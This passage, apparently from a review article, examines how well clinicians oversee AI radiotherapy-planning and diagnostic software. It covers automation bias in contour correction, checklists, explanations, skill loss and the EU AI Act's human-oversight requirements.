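An earlier experiment at the same hospital found that reviewers can feel confident in a review that has failed. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested people at three points where the Radiation Planning Assistant requires human approval. They told participants that the session was about ease of use and didn't mention that some of the material contained errors.

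In one test, physicists had to approve contours before planning. The researchers had deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target, which left a visible gap. The first physicist caught one of two planted errors and rated their confidence 5 out of 5. The team then found and fixed a software fault that had hidden a warning, and restarted the test with the missing slices as the only error. None of the later physicists noticed the gap, and their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

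The physicists later explained that they had seen the approval as a step to get through before planning could start. Some didn't feel entitled to question an oncologist's contours, and reading the slices in a long PDF made gaps easy to overlook. Nealon and colleagues concluded that a clinic shouldn't count this step as a check on contours, and that the oncologist has to review them carefully before approving the plan.

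A reviewer can also notice an error and still let it through. One of the five technologists who reviewed scans in the same study named every planted error aloud but approved all the scans because of distractions in the room.

### Correcting a draft that is wrong

Reviewers often edit the software's output instead of only accepting or rejecting it. An experiment at University Hospital Essen in Germany suggests that doctors don't end up with the same contour when they edit a poor draft as when they edit a good one.

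The experiment concerned online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff replan treatment using that day's scan. The bladder changes shape from day to day and fills during the session, so a plan from last week may miss part of the target. Software carries the target's contour over to the new scan, and a doctor corrects it.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, searched 213 past treatment sessions for places where contours from two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. They chose 13 of these places near fixed landmarks, such as the pubic bone, where they could work out the correct position by copying the contour from an earlier scan. Thirteen physicians then corrected drafts from both algorithms and from a third method that copied the old contour. The physicians saw the drafts in random order over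 three sessions and didn't know which method had produced each one.

In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the draft that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. This count doesn't show how much error remained. If a physician reduced the error from 10 mm to 2 mm in one draft and from 3 mm to 1 mm in the other, the first would still be worse, but few people would be concerned.

More worrying, the corrected contours kept about 70% of the draft's error on average, so a draft 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out. The best physician removed 57% of the error and the worst removed none. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience kept about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than newer colleagues.

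The physicians made larger changes to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they still didn't change it enough. Psychologists call this anchoring, or adjusting too little from a given starting value. Guberina and colleagues describe their result as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers have also found this bias in other medical specialties.

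Image quality may explain part of the result. Scans from a treatment machine show soft tissue less clearly than planning scans do, and a physician who can't see the edge of the target has good reason to rely on the draft. This would work well in most places, since the two algorithms typically differed by less than 2 mm outside the chosen stretches. But the same reliance is excessive where a draft is off by a centimetre, and the physicians apparently couldn't identify those places well enough.

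Guberina and colleagues chose places where the algorithms disagreed, so their 70% figure doesn't describe the average contour. The effect on dose was modest. With a 3 mm safety margin, 3 of the 13 missed regions still received too little dose after correction, and with a 7 mm margin only one did. The regions were small, with a median volume of 1.4% of the target's.

### When doctors agree on the wrong outline

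Having more people correct the same draft may not help much. When Guberina and colleagues combined all the physicians' corrections into one consensus contour, it still had 62% of the draft's error, which was not significantly less than the average physician's contour had.

Doctors who edit the same automated draft can agree more closely with each other and still be wrong. Suppose each doctor's final contour is 70% the draft and 30% their own reading of the scan. Two doctors who would have drawn an edge 5 mm apart from scratch will now draw it 1.5 mm apart. If the draft is 10 mm off and their own readings are right on average, both will end up about 7 mm from the true edge.

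Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, found a similar pattern in real contours. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs from scratch, then corrected AI drafts for the same patients two months later. A panel of three experts drew reference contours for comparison.

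| Overlap for the target (1 is perfect) | Contours from scratch | Corrected AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist and the reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist and the reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The uncorrected drafts had an overlap of only 0.74 with the reference. Correcting them helped, but both oncologists had done better contouring from scratch. The first oncologist was also less accurate on the rectum when starting from a draft. For the bladder, which has a clearer edge, the corrected drafts were at least as good as contours drawn from scratch.

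Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation. They also suggest that the oncologists may have judged the drafts good enough and decided that further changes wouldn't affect the treatment, in which case stopping there would be a reasonable use of time. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody asked the oncologists why they stopped editing.

The dose calculations don't settle the question either, because a plan optimised for a slightly wrong contour will usually look fine on that contour, as the plans with wrong margins did in Houston. New plans based on the corrected drafts met the hospital's dose criteria, which Arjmandi and colleagues take as a sign that the differences had little clinical effect. A better test would measure the dose from those plans on the reference contours.

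Most research on this subject can't detect automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on software. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which doctors or other staff edited automatic contours. Nearly all found that people agreed more when they started from a draft, but only one, by Arjmandi and colleagues, explicitly assessed automation bias. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the contours are better, because it may reflect how closely doctors follow the software.

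### Reviewing while the patient waits

Adaptive treatment leaves reviewers less time to correct a bad draft because the patient has to lie still on the table while staff check the contours and the new plan. Physicists can't test the plan on a dummy first, as they can with an ordinary plan, so they rely on calculations and automatic checks.

Spending more time on corrections doesn't necessarily make the treatment more accurate. The bladder keeps filling while the doctor corrects its outline, so even a careful contour may be out of date by the time treatment starts. A doctor may therefore be right to leave a small error alone, but it is hard to judge the size of an error under pressure.

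Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, combined eleven risk analyses and counted 300 ways adaptive treatment could fail. Based on the original teams' scores, about half were in the highest risk class. Human and process errors accounted for 144 entries and contouring for 124, and most of the high-risk failures could occur while the patient is on the table. Examples include contouring an organ badly or accepting a poor plan because of time pressure, and delivering the old plan instead of the new one.

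Reviewers can't see some errors. Older versions of one adaptive system stretched the original planning scan to fit the patient's anatomy that day and calculated the dose on the result. Users couldn't inspect this step, so a mistake in it could enter the plan undetected.

These counts reflect the failures teams worried about more than the failures that occurred. Balaji and colleagues note that centres new to adaptive treatment rated many failures as high-risk, while experienced centres rated the same ones lower. They also avoided multiplying scores, because a rare, severe failure and a common, minor one can have the same product. In one of the eleven analyses, by Colbert and colleagues, changing from conventional image-guided treatment to an adaptive workflow lowered the overall risk scores, partly because of automatic checks. Adaptive treatment also corrects for changes in anatomy, which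 an unchanged plan does not.

### Safeguards with measured effects

Checklists have the most direct evidence of helping reviewers catch errors. In the 2022 study by Nealon and colleagues, eight physicists each reviewed ten plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, five of which contained planted errors. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%). Detection of plans scaled to too high or too low a dose rose from 25% to 75%.

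The physicists had also become more familiar with the software by the second round, which could explain some of the improvement. Nealon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they randomly assigned physicists in training to work with or without a checklist. They had shortened the checklist to 18 items because most of the physicists had found the long version tedious. Trainees with the checklist caught 70% of errors and those without it caught 53%, but with only 14 people, the difference could be due to chance. Some trainees had also dropped out of the checklist group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

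The checklist didn't make up for a lack of knowledge. One plan didn't cover the target as prescribed. None of the eight trainees without the checklist noticed, and only one of the six with it did. All the experienced physicists caught this kind of error once they had the checklist.

Redesigning a form can help too. In the 2023 study, Nealon and colleagues asked four trainee oncologists to compare request forms with prescriptions, and they caught six of eight planted errors. The trainees complained that the form packed the lymph node selections for head and neck patients into a dense list. The team rearranged the list by side of the neck, and five new trainees caught all ten errors. The numbers are tiny and the two groups were different people, but the change adds no time to anyone's work.

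Independent automatic checks are well suited to catching mismatches between records. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a script that compares more than 50 items in the planning system and the patient's records in about ten seconds. The script found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans awaiting a physicist's review, and in 37.1% of a separate group of 159 plans that physicists had already approved.

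Most of these errors were minor, such as a schedule that listed two kinds of positioning image when the doctor had prescribed one. Physicists may have seen some of them and not thought them worth correcting. The figures don't measure how many errors the physicists caught, because the two groups contained different plans. Even so, a person who reads dozens of matching numbers every day will miss some mismatches that a script would catch.

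The script leaves people to check contour quality and whether the plan reflects what the doctor intended. It could compare a margin with the department's standard if someone wrote that rule. But if a doctor wanted a different margin for a particular patient, the script could account for that only if the doctor had recorded it where the script could read it.

### Safeguards that nobody has tested yet

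After their experiment, the researchers and physicists in Houston discussed what might work better than review. They put institution-wide default margins first, so that users would rarely need to enter one. Their second choice was an alert on the request form that appears whenever someone changes the default and warns that later reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake. Court and colleagues are adding both to the Radiation Planning Assistant but haven't measured their effect. They cite evidence from other fields that well-timed alerts can work, but note that people may ignore them if there are too many.

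Defaults should prevent typing errors, but they make the other error in the 2019 analysis more likely, where the doctor wants something unusual and nobody changes the default. An alert that appears only when someone changes the default can't catch this error. The form could ask the doctor to confirm the margin for each patient, but people may learn to click through without reading.

The group ranked user training and written warnings last. In the checklist study, only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees went through all the training material, even though they were taking part in a safety experiment.

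*Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (2026) proposes compulsory stopping points, standard names and clear labels for a plan's status. It warns that automatic targets can be too small and so receive too little dose. The doctor would review the dose only after accepting the contours. If a contour were wrong, the doctor would correct it and the software would make a new plan. This order makes sense because a dose display isn't useful when the target is in the wrong place. Labels alone may achieve less, since the physicists in Houston overlooked labels that marked wrong margins.

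Another option is to plan for the errors that reviewers leave in place. Guberina and colleagues argue that the safety margin in adaptive treatment should allow for whatever the doctor fails to correct. Their results suggest that if copying the old contour unchanged required a 10 mm allowance for changes in anatomy, the corrected contour would still need about 7 mm. That allowance would expose more healthy tissue than a perfect correction would, so the patient would gain less from adaptive treatment.

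Clinics could also test their own reviewers. Nealon and colleagues planned to give new users of the Radiation Planning Assistant several plans with planted errors and let them start only if they found every error. A physicist who catches 67% of errors, as in the study by Gopan and colleagues, would find all of five planted errors only about one time in seven. A department that adopted this requirement would have to retrain many competent people, or use the results to decide which errors a script should look for instead.

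## What research on clinicians and AI says about expert oversight

The physicists in Houston and the doctors in Essen could have corrected every error they left in place. Expert oversight makes treatment safer only if experts overrule the software often enough when it is wrong and rarely enough when it is right. Researchers have studied this in radiotherapy and other specialties, mostly with past patients or written cases. How well clinicians judge when to overrule the software depends a lot on how easily they can check its advice.

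### Dose decisions for lung and liver cancer

Doctors sometimes change the dose partway through radiotherapy, depending on how the tumour and healthy organs have responded. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, tested how software affects that decision. Their system, ARCliDS, uses scans and other measurements to predict the chance of tumour control and of side effects at each possible dose per session, then recommends a dose.

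In a study described in a preprint by Niraula and colleagues, 13 physicians and residents reviewed past cancer cases. Nine reviewed eight lung cancer patients and eight reviewed nine liver cancer patients, with four people doing both. For each patient, they looked at the plan and scans, chose a dose for the remaining sessions and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They then saw the AI's recommendation with graphs of the predicted outcomes, chose a dose again and rated their trust in the advice.

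| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose per session | 2 Gy | 10 Gy |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Direction of most changes | Higher dose (76%) | Lower dose (74%) |
| Agreement between physicians before the advice | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Agreement between physicians after the advice | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, roughly the share of the variation in chosen doses that comes from differences between patients. A correlation of 0.20 means the dose still depended much more on who chose it, and on chance, than on the patient. The estimates are very rough, with a range of 0.04 to 0.58 for lung cancer after the advice. Everyone had seen the same recommendation, so their choices would probably have converged somewhat even if it had been poor, as the corrected contours did in Essen.

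Physicians mostly moved towards the recommended dose, and those who had started further from it moved further (correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody had read the advice, because someone who picks an unusually high dose the first time will tend to pick a lower one the second time, and the recommendation will usually be lower too. The study had no group that reconsidered its doses without advice, so it could not show how much of the movement was due to the software.

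Physicians' confidence was more closely related to their usual practice than to the recommendation. For liver cancer, they were more confident in doses close to the standard one, and this correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.48 after they saw the recommendation. For lung cancer, it was weak and not statistically significant. When physicians changed the dose, they mostly raised it for lung cancer and lowered it for liver cancer. In both cases, they tended to gain confidence when they moved the dose in the opposite direction, though these correlations were weak.

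Two of the nine physicians in the lung group never changed a dose. One pointed out that several large trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer, and wrote that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". This physician changed two decisions in the liver group, so the objection was to the lung recommendations, not to software in general. The other gave every recommendation the highest trust rating and still changed nothing. Niraula and colleagues class both as people who did not believe in the system, but a physician who had already chosen similar doses would also have reported high trust and changed nothing.

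The study can't show whether the decisions got better, because each patient received only one dose and the outcomes of other doses are unknown. Niraula and colleagues scored each decision from 0 to 1 by multiplying the predicted chance of tumour control by the predicted chance of avoiding side effects. The changed decisions scored an average of 0.001 higher for lung cancer and 0.006 higher for liver cancer. The predictions came from ARCliDS, so moving towards its advice could improve the score even where the model was wrong.

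The liver predictions show how this could happen. The tumour had stayed under control in 95 of the 99 patients whose data trained the model, so the model had only four failures to learn from and predicted a high chance of control at almost every dose. A physician who saw that nearly flat curve had good reason to choose a lower dose, but the curve may have been flat only because the data contained so few failures.

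Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but they could hardly have detected it because they didn't include advice they knew to be wrong. According to The ASCO Post's *AI May Boost Efficacy of Cancer Care*, the researchers also think physicians may need to trust the technology more for it to work better. More trust would help patients only if the recommendations were better than the physicians' own choices, which the study didn't establish.

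### When the advice is wrong

An older experiment did include wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the findings are. Each image was shown with a category supposedly suggested by AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

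The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is calculated from the other two percentages, for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
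| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| The suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Wrong suggestions misled readers in every group. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. But 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would accept, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Readers also had a suggestion for every image, so the results compare performance with correct and incorrect suggestions and can't show how they would have done without any.

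Newer studies disagree about how much experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. Each group's result is based on 30 readings, probably from three readers with ten scans each. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, concludes that correct advice helps junior doctors most and that wrong advice can also harm them most. More experienced doctors benefited too, as emergency specialists in that study improved a great deal on subtle cases.

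Software can mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations. When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same kind of case without AI. The study included many more AI errors than a clinic would see, but the finding still matters for plan review. A physicist who sees no warning from an automatic check may look less carefully at the things the check never examined.

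People can also accept advice that they say they don't trust much. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper describes a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, but more when it was right. Dermatologists classifying skin images can check a suggestion against what they see, while a nurse with a short written case may have nothing to check it against.

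Training may not prevent these errors. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Half the physicians received suggestions with serious errors in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the flawed suggestions without eliminating it.

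### Does the reviewer improve on the software?

A reviewer adds something if the corrections outnumber the mistakes that the reviewer introduces. Suppose the software is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer ends up right in a share a of those cases and a share b of the others. The final accuracy is:

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is higher than the software's own accuracy, p, only when p is below b / (b + 1 − a). For the very experienced radiologists, a was 0.823 and b was 0.455, so the limit is 72%. For the inexperienced ones, it is 49%. If the software's accuracy were above these limits and the readers behaved as they did in the experiment, their reviews would reduce the number of correct answers. Readers would probably behave differently with better software, and a disagreement of one BI-RADS category may not matter to the patient, so these limits illustrate the problem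 and don't predict clinical results.

Plan review also differs because rejecting a sound plan and approving a flawed one have unequal consequences. Suppose 95 of every 100 automated plans are sound and reviewers perform like the very experienced radiologists. They would send back about 17 sound plans and stop about two of the five flawed ones. If each unnecessary replan takes a dosimetrist an hour, sparing two patients a bad plan may justify the extra work. The replans are harder to justify when each patient is waiting with a brachytherapy applicator in place.

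Some people with access to a strong model gain almost nothing from it. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with ordinary references. The model alone scored 92% on the same cases. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would leave room for an even larger gap between the model's score alone and the scores of physicians using it.

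Screening trials have had much better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which can be a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

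Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how much effort checking takes. In a mammogram, the software marks a spot and the radiologist looks at it. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it fits treatment planning. A reviewer can quickly check a dose limit but can't rule out that a better plan exists without seeing the alternatives.

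### What explanations do

Explanations should help reviewers reject bad advice, but they may instead make all advice more convincing. The table shows the difference for 100 invented plans, ten of them flawed.

| | Sound plans approved (of 90) | Flawed plans approved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 5 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 81 | 6 |
| Explanation that helps reviewers check | 81 | 3 |

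A department that counted approvals would get totals of 77, 87 and 84 and conclude that the persuasive explanation worked best. A survey of users' trust could easily give the same impression. Distinguishing the two kinds of explanation requires a test that includes known flaws.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect AI explanations to improve expert oversight by default. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that visual or written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. One technical reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanation methods produce an approximate account after the model has made its prediction. Small changes to the input can change that account, and two methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

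The simulated AI in the mammography experiment displayed a heatmap over the image that seemed to explain its suggestion. Readers still followed the wrong suggestions. The experiment didn't compare readers with and without the heatmap, so the heatmap may have helped a little, made things worse or had no effect.

Dratsch proposes showing users how confident the system is in each answer, according to RSNA. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. It would also have to change what clinicians do. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the software than without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence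 didn't depend on whether the software was right.

The graphs in the dose-decision study were more useful because several physicians used them to question the software. Some found it odd that the predicted risk of lung complications rose so little over a wide range of doses, or that the error bars were so small. Others ignored the recommended dose and used the curves to find one with a lower risk of side effects. Physicians could compare the graphs with their own knowledge, whereas a sentence that justifies one dose mainly encourages them to agree.

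Planning software that shows several plans, as BRIGHT does, offers similar help. A planner built on a language model could instead generate fluent explanations, which Sánchez suspects may sound more certain than the output deserves. Before a clinic relies on such explanations, its staff should review some that accompany flawed plans, to learn whether the text helps them find the flaws.

### Skills that reviewers no longer practise

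The best direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

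The true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Doctors might, for instance, have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have polyps, leaving patients less likely to have them in the group without it. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly.

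Plan reviewers face a somewhat different risk. An endoscopist who loses the habit of searching can still recognise a polyp when the software marks it. But a physicist reviewing a plan has to know what was achievable, which people learn by trying to lower the rectum dose and seeing when target coverage gets worse. A physicist who no longer makes plans may still notice a broken dose limit but not see that a plan meeting every limit could have been much better. Cardenas and Harms had no evidence on this point, and the Polish result makes the worry more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

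Training the next generation may be harder than maintaining the skills of current staff. Where experience protected people in these experiments, they had probably gained most of it working without AI. A dosimetrist who starts in a department with automated planning may have built few plans from scratch after ten years. Years of experience would then overstate how well that person can judge a plan.

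Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before seeing the software's output, and that they regularly practise without the software. In planning, a physicist could write down the organ doses they expect from the anatomy before opening the automated plan. This takes a minute or two and leaves a record that can show whether their estimates are getting worse. Neither measure is supported by a trial.

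Sánchez also proposes regular tests of unassisted performance, but a single department would struggle to detect a modest decline. If a physicist normally catches 68% of planted errors, a yearly test with 20 errors has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The test could not distinguish a six-point fall, like the one in Poland, from chance variation. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 1,000 planted errors before the decline and 1,000 after it. Hospitals would have to pool their results, which would still show only how reviewers perform as a group.

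### What the rules require

Professional guidance, such as the American physicists' guideline on plan review, already makes named people responsible for each plan. Callens and colleagues, a working group from a 2023 workshop of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, warn that automation can bring complacency, too much data, and attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one display and misses the rest. They recommend giving people and software complementary roles, using checklists, and learning systematically from incidents. These are aims for a department, and they don't specify how well a reviewer must perform.

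The European Union's AI Act goes further in its requirements for human oversight. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
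- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely.

Most planning software that uses AI will probably fall under these rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce its output, according to the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A deep-learning dose predictor clearly does this, but a script that only follows rules written by staff may not. Two planning systems that produce similar plans could therefore be subject to different legal duties.

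None of this applies to planning software yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for other high-risk uses, such as those listed in the Act's Annex III, start on 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

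The requirements could still change before they apply. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which ones. A separate reform of device law could limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. In September, the German association of technical inspection bodies warned that this would take medical devices out of the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The European Parliament plans to vote on the reform in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

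Even in its present form, the Act calls for awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but it can't control how many plans a hospital expects a physicist to check in a morning. The amended duty to support staff's knowledge of AI doesn't specify a level of knowledge, and the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that a course would not be enough.

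The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a result when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other body features, with some exceptions. It has no similar rule for medical treatment, and the Essen results suggest that a second reviewer who starts from the same draft would add little.

### A safeguard, or someone to blame?

The argument for human review is that people have information the software lacks. Planners in Eindhoven rejected automated plans for a group of patients whom the software handled badly. In the dose-decision study, a physician drew on trial results that contradicted the advice. An oncologist may know that a patient would accept more side effects for a better chance of cure. Responsibility may also make people more careful, since Dratsch says that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias. If so, naming a responsible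 person is part of how review works.

Critics reply that people may sign for decisions they never really examined. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one critic says, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Sánchez makes a similar point about rules that a clinician could satisfy by countersigning a recommendation without reading it. The Houston physicists did nearly the same thing when they approved a contour with a visible gap.

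Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. In a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Clinicians cannot detect some errors by seeing one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when Wong and colleagues independently evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had been free to ignore the model, but nobody had seen enough cases together to know how poorly it performed.

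The same could happen with planning software after an update. If the new version gave the parotid gland 1 Gy more on average, and the dose varied between patients with a standard deviation of 6 Gy, no reviewer could notice the change in a single plan. Comparing 600 patients before the update with 600 after would detect it about four times in five. A doctor who approved one of those plans would have done nothing wrong, and holding that doctor responsible wouldn't protect later patients.

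Both sides are therefore right about different errors, and a department can divide the responsibility accordingly:

| Error | What someone needs in order to see it | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard aims don't suit this patient | The medical notes and time to read them | The oncologist, before planning |
| Missing slices in a target contour | A clear view of the contour on every slice | The oncologist, with an automatic check for gaps |
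| Wrong safety margin | The department's standard and the doctor's request | Whoever sets the default on the request form |
| A much better plan was possible | Other plans for the same patient | The developer, by showing alternatives |
| Plans get slightly worse after an update | Results from hundreds of patients | The physicist who monitors the software |

Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the software's advice, and that they give a better reason than "the software recommended it." Sánchez adds that these records would help hospitals interpret how often staff overrule the software. If staff almost never overrule it, the software may be excellent, the cases may be simple, or staff may not have time to disagree.
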